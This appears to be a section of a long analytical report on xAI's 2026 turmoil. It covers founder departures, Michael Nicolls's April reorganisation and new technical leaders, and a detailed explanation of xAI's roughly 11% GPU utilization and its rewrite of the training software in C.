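The merger may have made it easier for the founders to afford to leave, because it gave them shares in SpaceX, which hoped to go public as early as June. Zhang has since put $100 million of his own money into Epochal, Constantin writes, citing Bloomberg, so at least one founder could easily afford to go without a salary. But companies commonly hand over founders' shares in stages over about four years. On that schedule, a founder who left in March 2026, three years after xAI began, would have given up a sizeable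 block of shares shortly before the planned listing. The shares' effect on the departures is guesswork without the terms of the founders' contracts.

The Next Web blames Musk's management style. It says this style has worked very well for building rockets and cars but less well in research, where the best people have plenty of other offers and little patience with upheaval. It compares xAI with Twitter, which lost about 80% of its staff within months of Musk's purchase in 2022. The comparison is loose because xAI's founders, unlike Twitter's employees, had chosen to work for Musk. But the broader argument fits xAI's record fairly well, since the company built data centres quickly and its difficulties were mostly in the teams that made models and products.

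Pressure over Grok's performance is probably the best single explanation for the timing of the departures. It was growing in the weeks when most of the founders left, and it can account for the disputes, the exhaustion and the treatment of Zhang. The evidence for this explanation is good for Zhang and fair for Ba. For Wu, Dai, Kroiss and Nordeen, the evidence is mostly when they left.

By the end of March, three of the four team leaders from February had gone, along with the man who had helped Musk coordinate their priorities. In the year to February, xAI had also parted with its general counsel, finance chief and head of product engineering, none of whom were founders. Nolan had warned that further departures could worry investors ahead of SpaceX's share sale, and a shareholder group later complained about the departures.

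## April 2026: Michael Nicolls becomes president and names new technical leaders

Ross Nordeen's exit on 27 March 2026 left Musk as the only founder still at xAI. Around 8 April, Business Insider reported on a memo to xAI's staff from Michael Nicolls, a senior vice president at SpaceX. Nicolls wrote that the company was "clearly behind" its competitors and was taking action to catch up as quickly as possible. He named new leaders for model training, products, data and computing, effective immediately.

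### The April memo

Business Insider quotes only four words of the memo, including "clearly behind", and paraphrases the rest. That phrase was a broader admission than Musk's in March, when he said Grok was behind in coding. The article gives no measure of the gap, and its list of rivals (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) is Business Insider's own.

Nicolls described the performance of xAI's chips in training as "embarrassingly low" and said the company planned to improve it significantly within two months. This was a more useful target than Musk's promises to overtake other companies' coding tools, because xAI could measure the result without waiting to see what Anthropic or OpenAI released next.

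Nicolls also said that xAI was working on job titles that better described what people did. Senior roles there had been changing faster than outsiders could follow. For example, The Information's leadership chart credits Toby Pohlen with a bigger role, though it was updated on 27 February, a day after Pohlen left.

Besides the memo, the article cited a person with knowledge of the change, who said that Nicolls had taken the title of president. Others said that engineers from Tesla and SpaceX had come to xAI's office in Palo Alto, California, to help with the changes, and that xAI had recently dismissed several recruiters. The dismissals are puzzling because Musk had spent March trying to win back candidates whom xAI had turned down. Perhaps he blamed the recruiters for those rejections, or expected to find more staff at SpaceX and Tesla.

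### Catching Claude

Many teams at xAI had a single mission, to catch Claude, Anthropic's family of models, according to a July Bloomberg report summarised in Elmarhar's *Chaos at xAI* (2026). They treated every major Anthropic update as a new benchmark for Grok, and some of the company's Slack channels were named after Claude. The parts of the memo that Business Insider published do not single out one rival.

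TLDR (2026), a technology newsletter, summarizes what is probably the same report more mildly, calling catching up with Claude one of the company's goals. Neither summary dates the goal or attributes it to Nicolls, so he may have set it in April or inherited it.

Claude was an obvious choice either way. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026), published two weeks after the memo, reports that some xAI employees wrote code with Claude and other rival tools instead of Grok. Some SpaceX engineers had also been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because it was less effective. xAI had meanwhile spent months trying to persuade businesses to use Grok for coding.

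This target is useful because an engineer who works with Claude all day knows where Grok falls short and can turn each failure into a test for the next version. But Anthropic decides when the target moves. If a new Claude model does well at long programming jobs, xAI's teams have a reason to switch to that problem, and by the time they finish, Anthropic may have released something else. Following a rival this closely can help a company narrow the gap, but it makes getting ahead hard.

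### Nicolls and the powers of a president

Nicolls had been vice president of engineering at Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which began 2026 with more than 9,000 satellites in orbit and about nine million customers. In December 2025 he complained on X that a satellite from a Chinese launch had passed within about 200 metres of a Starlink satellite because its operator had not shared its path. At the New Year he announced, also on X, that SpaceX would lower about 4,400 satellites from roughly 550 kilometres to 480 kilometres during 2026, mainly for safety.

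Some of this experience applies to an AI company. Starlink's engineers maintain thousands of machines, some of which are always failing, and must update the software on all of them without interrupting service. A large GPU cluster poses much the same problem. The experience helped less with judging research, which had also been difficult for the managers who reviewed the staff in March. Nicolls would need people he trusted to do that, and most of xAI's senior researchers had just left.

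The title of president doesn't show how much power Nicolls had, because senior executives at Musk's companies have had very different levels of authority. Gwynne Shotwell has been SpaceX's president since 2008 and runs its daily operations. Linda Yaccarino was chief executive of X from 2023 to 2025, but Musk kept control of the product and the engineers.

By 7 May, The Information's updated chart described Nicolls as "in charge of xAI". He could evidently assign people to senior posts. Musk now had one person to call, instead of the dozens who had at times reported to him directly, and that alone probably made the company easier to run.

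But Musk stayed closely involved. Briefly's *The pressure is ramping up at Elon Musk's AI startup*, which summarises a Business Insider report, cites current and former employees who said his involvement had changed how the company worked. They said leaders' roles had narrowed and projects had shifted quickly, and one described a constant "fire drill". Musk also replaced several leaders of the data centre team later in 2026, according to The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out*. Nicolls's position therefore seems to have been between Shotwell's and Yaccarino's. He managed the company from day to day, but Musk could still change its direction or staff at any time.

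### The new leaders

The table lists the people Business Insider named. The article gives joining dates for only three of them, all in March 2026. It spells Ginsberg's name "Ginsburg".

| Post | Person | Background | Joined xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | Devendra Chaplot | Facebook, Mistral AI, Thinking Machines Lab | March 2026 |
| Model factory and tooling | Aman Madaan | Doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University; led Grok Main and Voice from February | Before the February reorganisation |
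| Post-training and reinforcement learning | Aditya Gupta | – | – |
| Post-training for Grok Code | Beibin Li | Microsoft, Meta | – |
| Image and video training | Xuhui Jia | Google DeepMind | – |
| Image and video training | Yukun Zhu | – | – |
| Product | Andrew Milich | Cursor; earlier co-founded Skiff, an encrypted email company | March 2026 |
| Product | Jason Ginsberg | Cursor; earlier co-founded Skiff | March 2026 |
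| Physical infrastructure | Jake Palmer | – | – |
| Compute infrastructure | Daniel Dueri | Director of software engineering at SpaceX | – |
| Data | Matt Monson | Director of Starlink software at SpaceX | – |

Madaan was the only one of February's four team leaders still at the company, and Nicolls gave him a different job. Chaplot had been at xAI for a few weeks at most when he took over pre-training. xAI had said in January that Grok 5 was already in training, so other people had probably made the model's main design decisions before he took over.

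The president and the heads of compute infrastructure and data came from SpaceX, but AI researchers took charge of how the models learn. Two engineers from an AI coding company took charge of products.

The choice of Monson for data is the most debatable, because the managers who reviewed xAI's staff in March had paid particular attention to its training data. He did have experience with large volumes of data, and moving and filtering them is a big part of preparing material for a model. In a 2020 Reddit Q&A, he said that Starlink was generating more than five terabytes a day, and that one of the best ways to reduce this was to detect problems on board the satellites instead of sending everything to the ground.

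Deciding which data to keep is the harder part. A satellite's temperature reading is useful if the sensor works, but a programming exercise can be free of errors and still teach a model nothing, because it is too easy or the model has already trained on many like it. Usually the only way to find out is to train one small model with the exercises and another without them, then compare the two. Monson would have needed Chaplot's and Gupta's teams to run that comparison.

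### Pre-training, the model factory and post-training

Chaplot's post involved the largest single decisions. By a common rule of thumb, a pre-training run takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it trains on. With a fixed computing budget, a model twice as large can therefore train on only half as much text. Researchers look for the best balance between model size and amount of text by training a series of small models, plotting how the penalty for wrong predictions falls as the budget grows, and extending the curve to a run thousands of times larger.

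The head of pre-training also decides how much of the text should be code, mathematics or conversation. A mistake is expensive because it may not become obvious until the run is well advanced. Post-training can only partly repair a model trained on too little good code.

Chaplot's best-known papers are about making language models perform well with less computing power. He co-wrote *Mistral 7B* (2023), which describes a model built by the French company Mistral AI. With about 7 billion parameters, the model beat the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on every benchmark the team reported. He also co-wrote *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), which describes a model with 47 billion parameters. Each of its layers contains eight sub-networks, and a small router sends every token to only two of them. The model therefore uses about 13 billion parameters per token, so N in the formula is 13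 billion, not 47 billion.

That was useful experience for a company with many chips and disappointing results. But both papers list many authors, so Chaplot's own contribution is hard to judge from them, and Mistral trained these models on far smaller clusters than Colossus. His earlier research, at Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, was in a different field: he worked on teaching simulated robots to explore unfamiliar buildings.

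Madaan's "model factory" post covered the infrastructure, data pipelines and training workflows that xAI used to develop and improve its models, according to Business Insider. Suppose a researcher thinks that training Grok on 50,000 repaired software bugs would make it better at coding. Somebody has to remove duplicates and any examples that also appear in the tests, start two small training runs, score both models and record which version of the data went into each. If good tools automate most of this, the researcher may have an answer the next morning. Without them, it can take a week, and another team may unknowingly repeat the experiment.

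This work is easy to neglect when everyone is rushing to release the next model, so giving it its own leader was one of the more sensible changes in the memo. However, the limits of the post's responsibilities are unclear. Monson was responsible for data, Dueri for computing, and Madaan for the pipelines that connected the two.

Madaan's papers are mostly about how models use feedback and write code. In *Self-Refine* (2023), he and his colleagues had a model write an answer, criticise it and then rewrite it, with no further training. Across seven tasks, the revised answers did about 20 percentage points better on average than the first attempts. Answers to mathematics problems hardly improved, because the models often failed to detect their own mistakes. *PAL* (2022), which he also worked on, avoids some arithmetic errors by having the model write a short program that an ordinary computer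 then runs. For *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (2023), he and others collected more than 77,000 pairs of programs, each consisting of an original and a programmer's faster version.

On this evidence, Madaan would have been at least as natural a choice for post-training as for tooling. But he had just been running the main Grok team, so he knew which tools its researchers lacked and could tell the newcomers how things worked.

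Gupta's job as head of post-training is to choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, decide how to score the model's attempts and judge when more training has stopped helping. The choice of tasks matters a great deal because some tasks use GPU time without improving the model. In one common method, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the software compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts at a coding task pass the tests, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as 0.75 above average and each failure as 0.25 below it. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

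Tasks therefore have to be ones the model solves only some of the time. As the model improves, its trainers need a steady supply of harder tasks. Reinforcement learning for Grok 4 had already used about as much computing power as pre-training, so poor choices by Gupta could waste as much computing power as poor choices by Chaplot.

His expertise is harder to judge from publications, because several AI researchers publish under the name Aditya Gupta and Business Insider gives no earlier employer for him. Li, who had the separate post for Grok Code, co-wrote Microsoft's *AutoGen* (2023), which describes software that lets several AI agents work on a task together. For example, one agent can write a program while another runs it and reports the errors. Coding tools such as Claude Code depend on a similar cycle of writing, running and correcting code.

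### From products to stages

In February, Musk had divided xAI by product. Two months later, Nicolls divided most of the company by the steps in making a model.

Chaplot's role filled the main gap in the old structure by making the shared base model one person's only job. The teams would also have less reason to build duplicate tools. If the pre-training and post-training teams both wanted Colossus for the same month, they could take the dispute to Nicolls instead of waiting for Musk.

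The April structure makes it harder to say who is responsible when a product disappoints. If customers complain that Grok keeps breaking working code, Monson's data may contain bad examples, Chaplot may have used too little code in pre-training, or Li's tests may reward the wrong behavior. The product may also fail to show the model the right files. Each team can suspect another in good faith. In February, the head of the coding team would have had to find the cause in any of these areas.

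Steve Jobs made a similar change when he returned to Apple in 1997. He replaced the separate business units with functional groups such as hardware, software and design. This served Apple well, but it left top management to settle many disputes between functions. Jobs had plenty of time and strong opinions about the products, whereas Nicolls was new to AI and had to keep Musk satisfied.

xAI did not follow the principle all the way. Li's post belonged to one product, and Jia and Zhu were responsible for models that make images and video. There are good reasons for both exceptions. Coding was the area in which Musk most wanted to catch up, and video models need different training data and often a different design. But Gupta and Li now both had a claim on how Grok should behave after pre-training. Training that makes a model better at code can make it worse in conversation, and the published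 list leaves open which of them would decide.

Coding and Macrohard also lacked a clear owner on the product side. Business Insider reported that Milich and Ginsberg were in charge of Grok Main, Grok Voice and Grok Imagine. It didn't list coding among their products, although both had come from a company that made a coding tool, and it named no new leader for Macrohard. The article may just have omitted coding, but the lack of a Macrohard leader fits the reports in March that the project was on hold.

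A reorganisation also takes time, whichever structure is better. The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again* noted in March that Musk was saying, for at least the second time, that xAI needed to be rebuilt. By April, the people working on Grok had worked under two structures in two months, and several of February's teams had lost their leaders before they had a fair chance to improve anything.

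### Engineering discipline and research

Observers disagreed about what SpaceX's managers could do for xAI. Optimists thought xAI had enough talent and chips but lacked engineering discipline, which SpaceX could supply. AllMind's *Musk Turns to Loyalists to Rebuild xAI Ahead of SpaceX IPO*, a summary and commentary for investors, describes Musk bringing in executives from Tesla, Starlink, his brain-implant company Neuralink and his network of investors. It suggests that this could help xAI fill posts more easily and try things faster, but raises concerns about employees leaving and about how much would depend on Musk.

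xAI's troubles in early 2026 give this view some support, from Macrohard's suspended data collection to the confusion over who ran coding and the poor performance of the chips. A well-run engineering company avoids most problems of this kind by checking samples early, giving each system an owner and measuring how its machines perform. None of that requires a new idea about AI.

The opposite view was that a research laboratory cannot be run like a factory. In February, SatNews (2026) wrote of a reported clash between xAI's academic origins and SpaceX's "military-grade" intensity. Engineers still at xAI said the rigid milestones of the Starship and Starlink programmes were replacing exploratory work.

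This is a little unfair to SpaceX, which is unusually willing to fail in public. Several Starships broke up or exploded in 2025, and the company kept launching them. The more important difference is that a failed rocket test is easier to interpret than an AI experiment. When a rocket explodes, everyone knows that the test went wrong, and the sensor readings usually help narrow down the cause. An AI experiment may end with a model that scores half a point higher than the last one, which could be a real improvement or luck, and an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one.

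Researchers who have to report progress every week tend to choose safe experiments, or to tune the model to do better on the test their manager is watching. xAI's habit of measuring itself against each new Claude model probably added to this pressure.

Much of a laboratory's work resembles a factory's. Cleaning data, replacing failed chips and starting a training run on schedule all benefit from routine. Nicolls's appointments mostly respected the difference between this work and research, since he left the training posts to AI researchers and put an engineer from SpaceX in charge of computing. A critic of the factory approach could reasonably object to his choice for data, but would have little reason to object to Chaplot or Li.

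The AllMind commentary said that if people kept leaving xAI over the next three to six months, and Musk had to keep moving senior managers over from Tesla and SpaceX, the company would still be in "triage mode". Both things happened. On 8 June, Jack Garabedian, a Starlink engineer who had been at SpaceX since 2021, took over the team of several hundred experts who help train Grok, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). He replaced Diego Pasini, a college-aged engineer who had been at xAI for a year and a half. The data centre leaders Musk appointed later also came from SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses.

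The Information reported in the summer that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok had left since the merger, in addition to the co-founders. Meta and Thinking Machines, two of Chaplot's former employers, were hiring from the company. These losses support the warning about factories more than the hope for discipline, but not all of them reflect opposition to the new management. The total includes layoffs and firings, and it counts departures from February, two months before Nicolls became president. In November the company also laid off about 60 people, most of the team behind Grok Imagine, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

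Musk still saw a problem in August, when he told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. That was only four months after the memo, which is not long to plan, train and release a large model. The optimists will find it harder to explain IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, published on 25 November 2026, more than seven months after Nicolls took over. It reports that Musk renamed the chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", a gibe at the company's practice of renting data centre capacity to rivals. Musk may have meant the name to goad his engineers, but he probably wouldn't have chosen it if he thought better discipline had already solved the problem.

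## Why xAI's chips did so little training work, and what was done about it

In the April memo, Nicolls promised to significantly improve xAI's "embarrassingly low" training performance within two months. Business Insider gave no figure for that performance, but The Information soon reported that xAI had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs and that its model FLOPs utilization (MFU) had been about 11% in recent weeks, according to a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company said that most of xAI's competitors had trouble getting past 40%, but still thought 11% was appallingly low.

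The article must have appeared by 1 May, the date of a short summary of it, *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026). Less than three months earlier, xAI's executives had been recruiting researchers by citing the size of the training cluster.

### How MFU works

MFU is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that goes into training:

MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip)

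The top half uses the rule of thumb for pre-training runs, which counts only the parameters active for each token. The six comes from one multiplication and one addition per parameter when the model makes its prediction, plus about four more operations to work out the corrections. The rule leaves out some of the work of comparing tokens with one another, which becomes important in very long texts, but it is still in everyday use. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from an AI start-up, counts training operations the same way.

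The bottom half of the formula is the manufacturer's figure, which for Nvidia's H100 is 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. The chip gets close to that only when it has a long run of large multiplications to do and all the data is already in place.

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 300 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, using 100,000 H100s. The run would need 6 × 300 billion × 20 trillion operations, or 3.6 × 10²⁵.

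| MFU | Tokens per second | Length of the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11% | 6 million | 38 days |
| 40% | 22 million | 10.5 days |
| 100% | 55 million | 4 days |

At 40%, the company could train the model, find out what was wrong with it, and train it twice more before a competitor at 11% finished its first run. Or it could use the same 38 days to train a model with 3.6 times as much computation.

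But MFU measures only how quickly the chips get through the work, not how much work a good model needs. Magic's training method matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, one of the leading openly available models, with about a fiftieth of the operations. A laboratory with a method like that could tolerate a poor MFU. xAI might have hoped to get one from Chaplot, but training would still have run on the same slow system.

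### Busy chips and idle chips

A chip with an MFU of 11% can be busy all day. It may be fetching numbers from memory, exchanging data with other chips or repeating a calculation because it had no room to store the result. This work uses electricity but doesn't count towards MFU. Some of the coverage misread the figure. Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, calculates that xAI was using the equivalent of about 60,000 chips, which makes it sound as if the other 490,000 were switched off. Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, pointed out that readers were confusing MFU with fleet utilization, the share of chips that have a job to do.

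Some of xAI's chips may well have been idle too. The Information describes training as "bursty": researchers use many GPUs at once, then few while they study the results and decide what to try next. Those gaps lower MFU only if it is averaged over the whole fleet. The 11% may be such an average, since the article applies it to xAI's chips in general without naming a training run. If a quarter of the chips were idle and the rest ran at 15%, the average would be about 11%. Better scheduling could reduce idle time, but slow training runs would need faster software.

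A good rival's 40% is a fairer comparison for xAI's 11% than the commonly used 100%, which nobody reaches on a large training run. At 11%, 500,000 chips do as much training as 137,500 of the same chips would at 40%. For 550,000 chips, the equivalent is about 151,000.

That is still a very poor result for xAI, since a competitor running at 40% could have done as much training with little more than a quarter as many chips. Going from 11% to 40% on its 500,000 GPUs would have added as much training capacity for xAI as buying another 1.3 million and running them at 11%.

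Mujtaba says the fleet consisted of H100s and H200s, which have the same peak speed. But xAI had said its computing power at the end of 2025 equaled that of more than a million H100s, and 550,000 of these chips could not have provided that. Many of the GPUs must have been GB200s or GB300s, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, whose peak speed is about two and a half times as high. If the software doesn't keep up with the faster chips, MFU will be lower on them even if a model trains in less time.

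### What other companies have reported

Google introduced MFU in *PaLM* (2022), its paper on the language model of that name, partly so that companies with different chips could compare results. The first figures in the table come from that paper, and the later ones come from *MegaScale* (2024), by ByteDance and Peking University, and Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

| Training run | Chips | MFU |
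| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, OpenAI (2020; Google's later estimate) | Nvidia V100s | 21% |
| PaLM, Google (2022) | 6,144 of Google's TPUs | 46% |
| 175-billion-parameter model, MegaScale (2024) | 12,288 Nvidia GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3 405B, Meta (2024) | 8,192 to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% |
| xAI's fleet (2026) | About 500,000 Nvidia GPUs | About 11% |

In 2020, OpenAI was getting about twice xAI's figure, with much less experience to draw on. But each of the older figures comes from one carefully prepared run on at most a thirtieth as many chips. Mujtaba writes that Meta and Google get 43% and 46% from their fleets. Those look like the Llama 3 and PaLM numbers from the table, in which case they are weak evidence of how either company's fleet was performing in 2026.

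Laboratories have published less about their largest runs since then. Costello (2026), in *xAI and 10X Training*, says that people get 40% on H100s and that some boast of nearly 50%, which agrees with the rival researcher. Costello was writing for Ceramic, which has its own training software and reports more than 80% on Nvidia's newer B200 chips. That is impressive, but the results it cites are for a model with 8 billion parameters on eight GPUs, and most of xAI's difficulties start with thousands of times as many chips.

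### Where the time goes

Every company with a large cluster loses time in the ways described below. xAI lost far more than most.

**Communication.** Suppose the company in the example spreads each copy of the model over 64 chips and processes 16 million tokens per step. At 40% MFU, a step lasts about 0.73 seconds. During each step, every chip has to send about 19 gigabytes of corrections to its counterparts in the other copies, which takes nearly 0.4 seconds over a connection that carries 50 gigabytes a second. Engineers avoid most of this delay by sending one layer's corrections while the chip is still calculating the next layer's. If they get the timing wrong, the chips have to stop and wait for the corrections to arrive.

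Extra chips make this harder. With 200,000 GPUs and the same 16 million tokens per step, each chip has half as much arithmetic to do but just as much data to send. The company could raise MFU by processing more tokens per step. But a model learns by making many small corrections, and past a certain point a larger batch makes each correction only slightly more accurate, so the extra arithmetic improves the model very little.

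Costello warns that engineers will be tempted to do this if their boss cares about MFU, and blames oversized batches for the weak results of Llama 3. The warning is sound, but the Llama 3 example is doubtful because Costello says Meta used batches as large as 64 million tokens, while Meta's paper gives a maximum of 16 million.

When a model has too many layers for one chip, engineers can arrange the chips in a pipeline, with the first few layers on one group of chips, the next few on another, and so on. Text goes through the groups in order, so the last group has nothing to work on at the start of a step, and the early groups run out of work at the end. If there are p groups and the batch is cut into m pieces, the share of time lost is (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1).

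With eight groups and the batch cut into eight pieces, the chips are idle 47% of the time. Cutting the batch into 32 pieces lowers this to 18%, but smaller pieces mean smaller multiplications, which GPUs do less efficiently.

An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory, so to run efficiently it has to use each number many times before fetching the next. Costello's rule is that a chip needs at least 256 tokens in each multiplication to do this.

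The chips are also short of memory. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the software stores each parameter along with its latest correction and a running record of past ones. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, cites a post of 8 April in which Musk said that Colossus II was training seven models at once, the two largest with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. At 16 bytes each, 6 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 1,200 H100s before training began.

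Engineers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Recalculating all of them adds about a third to the arithmetic, and none of the extra counts towards MFU.

**Failures and restarts.** Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Each time, engineers or their software have to remove the faulty part, load the last saved copy of the model and redo the training done since it was saved.

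Newer chips were not necessarily more reliable. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) list among the GB200's problems unreliability and downtime in the backplane, the wiring that joins the chips in a rack. Still, Meta kept its run productive more than 90% of the time. Losing 10% of the time would lower utilization from 40% to 36%, so failures alone can't explain 11%.

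Like Chaplot's Mixtral, Grok-1 was a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to only a few sub-networks, or experts. This saves arithmetic but makes it harder to use a GPU efficiently. In Costello's example, each expert receives one token in 32, so a chip with 2,048 tokens would have only 64 for each expert, a quarter of what Costello recommends. The usual solution is to collect tokens for the same expert from many chips, but Costello estimates that this takes eight times as much network traffic as another common way of dividing a layer.

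A company may sensibly accept a lower MFU. If a mixture-of-experts model learns as much as an ordinary one with a third of the computation, it is still the better choice at half the MFU.

In reinforcement learning, the model has to write out its attempts, one token at a time, before the software can score them. For every token, the chips must read all the active parameters from memory and then do only two operations with each. A GPU processing a single attempt would reach about 0.3% of its peak. Processing 32 attempts together raises the limit to roughly 11%, which happens to be xAI's figure. Real systems handle many more at once, but each attempt needs its own space in memory. Some attempts also run much longer than others, so chips that finish early may have to wait.

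One Hacker News commenter thought xAI's 11% would be unsurprising if the company was doing a lot of reinforcement learning. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the argument is reasonable because xAI had relied heavily on reinforcement learning for Grok 4. If the 11% included reinforcement learning and the rival's 40% covered only pre-training, the real gap between the companies was smaller than it looked.

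### What was different about xAI

Rivals also did plenty of reinforcement learning and used large clusters and mixture-of-experts models. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* attributes xAI's low utilisation partly to intermittent training and partly to slow connections when tens of thousands of GPUs had to synchronise. A later Bloomberg report makes the second explanation more convincing. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), Bloomberg found that SpaceX had run into delays connecting the original Colossus to two other campuses more than ten miles away. The original site also had an ageing network and a mixture of chip generations.

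Mixing chip types causes particular trouble when all the chips have to finish a step together. If an H100 and a GB200 get equal shares of the work, the GB200 could finish in 40% of the time the H100 takes and sit idle for the other 60%. Engineers can give the faster chip more work, but then they have to divide the model unevenly and adjust all the timings to match.

xAI may have had this problem because it built so quickly. It had bought whatever chips Nvidia could deliver and put them wherever it could find electricity, so by 2026 it had several generations of equipment on several sites. But The Information notes that xAI had a reputation for setting up its GPUs the way Nvidia recommends. If it deserved that reputation, the software was probably a bigger problem than the wiring.

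Staff departures probably made the problem worse. Free Malaysia Today's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026) reports that, after the merger, people left the teams responsible for the infrastructure xAI used to build its new models. A system for training across 100,000 chips contains many undocumented decisions about timing and memory, and newcomers have to work out which still matter.

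The May summary also says that some teams reran tests they had already completed in order to report better usage. If this is true, xAI's managers were watching the usage figures closely enough that staff began to inflate them, and the chips were doing even less useful work than the 11% figure indicates.

### A training stack in C

On 28 May, with less than two weeks of the two months left, Musk announced that SpaceX had almost finished the first version of its own training stack, written in C for a cluster of 220,000 GB300s. In the post, which Costello reproduces, he said the stack relied heavily on pipelines, got "as close to bare metal as possible" and could be more than ten times as fast as JAX on large training runs. Tesla North's *SpaceX Ditches Python* adds that the stack included a little C++ and that Musk intended it for Grok 5.

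JAX is Google's machine learning framework. Researchers describe a model in Python, which is easy to read and change. JAX works out the formulas for the corrections, and a compiler turns everything into instructions for the chips and can divide the work among them. xAI had used JAX since Grok-1. It was a natural choice, since many of xAI's founders came from Google and DeepMind, where JAX was widely used.

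A good framework spares researchers a lot of work. *Levanter* (Hall, Zhou and Liang, 2023) describes a training framework built on JAX that runs on both Nvidia's GPUs and Google's chips. With the same settings it gives exactly the same results every time, even if a run is interrupted and resumed, which makes it much easier to tell whether a change to a model helped. Anyone who replaces such a framework has to rebuild features like this or manage without them.

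C helps mainly because it lets programmers decide exactly where each number goes in memory and when each message leaves the chip, so they can send corrections while the chip does other work. A general-purpose compiler has to make these choices for thousands of different models and clusters, and may make them badly for a particular one, while xAI only needed software that worked for its own models and clusters. The gain has little to do with Python being a slow language, because the heavy arithmetic never runs in Python.

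In his post, Musk mentions connections that carry 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second. That would halve the sending time in the earlier example to just under 0.2 seconds. The plan also used a single type of chip, so fast GPUs wouldn't have to wait for slow ones.

Costello, who knows this kind of work well, suggests how much each trick might save:

- writing out the formulas for the corrections by hand: 10%
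- combining small operations into larger ones: 10%
- scheduling network traffic explicitly: 10%
- postponing calculations that nothing else is waiting for: 5%
- moving parameters between chips instead of intermediate results: 10%

Together these gains come to a little over 50%, which would take xAI from 11% to about 17%. Costello also describes larger savings in particular places, such as an eightfold cut in the data sent between two pipeline stages. But the list suggests that careful programming alone wouldn't make a reasonably good system ten times faster, so a speedup that large would mean something in the old system had been going badly wrong.

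But such software is hard to change. Costello says average researchers shouldn't follow this advice because it makes experiments more difficult. xAI could test new ideas in an ordinary framework and save the C version for its biggest runs, but it would then have to translate every successful idea into C, and a small mistake could spoil a run that costs many millions of dollars.

The rewrite was one part of xAI's work where experience from SpaceX applied almost directly. SpaceX's engineers write software for rockets and satellites, where they have to know exactly what a computer will do and when. 凤凰网 reports that people who had worked on the software for Starlink and Starship helped with the rewrite.

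### Could training really be ten times faster?

A tenfold improvement could not have started from 11% on the same chips, since ten times 11% is 110%. Either the old system was doing worse than 11% on the runs Musk had in mind, or the comparison included a change of hardware or number format.

Costello takes the first view. Even the best software gets only about 80% of a chip's peak, so a tenfold gain means xAI must have started below 8%. This figure is deduced from Musk's claim, so it can't also be evidence for it. There is a second report of a low starting point, but it is poorly sourced. *xAI Drops JAX, Builds Custom C Training Framework After <10% MFU*, an AI-generated article on gentic.news, cites the research firm SemiAnalysis for a figure of less than 10% for xAI's JAX software. That is close enough to The Information's 11% that both could describe the same system in different weeks.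 A tenfold gain from 4% would bring xAI to 40%, about level with its rivals.

A tenfold increase is also possible if Musk was comparing old chips with new ones. An H100 running at 11% of its peak does about 109 trillion useful operations a second. Ten times that is 1,090 trillion, which is more than an H100 can do but about 44% of a GB300's 16-bit peak of roughly 2,500 trillion. The new chips would then account for a factor of two and a half, and the software for a factor of four.

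A third possibility is that the new stack does more of its calculations with 8-bit numbers. A GB300 processes these twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but engineers must make sure the model still learns properly with the less precise arithmetic.

Musk's wording fits a comparison of two programs on the same cluster better than a comparison of two generations of chips. If that is what he meant, the claim is mostly about how badly xAI had been using JAX. Google trained PaLM with JAX and reached 46% utilization, so the framework can support efficient training, at least on the chips Google designed for it. A fourfold improvement would have been believable and valuable. Musk was describing potential when he said "over an order of magnitude", and the first version wasn't finished yet.

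### After the announcement

Two months from the memo would have been about 8 June. SpaceX may have met the target by then, but the target, as reported, had no number attached. Going from 11% to 16% would be a significant improvement but would still leave xAI far behind.

The rest of the software took longer. According to Tesla North, the next step after the training stack was to write the inference software in C, so that the same block of GB300s could run reinforcement learning for several models at high speed. This could matter as much as the training stack, because chips perform poorly while a model is writing its attempts.

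In December, Musk said the team had spent about six to eight months rewriting the software for training, reinforcement learning and inference from scratch in C and C++, according to 凤凰网. If the team had just finished, it would have started between April and June, around the time of the memo or soon after. Musk expected new models to benefit gradually. Neither that account nor the May announcement includes a measured MFU, and Grok 5, the model for which Musk had promised the new stack, was still unreleased.

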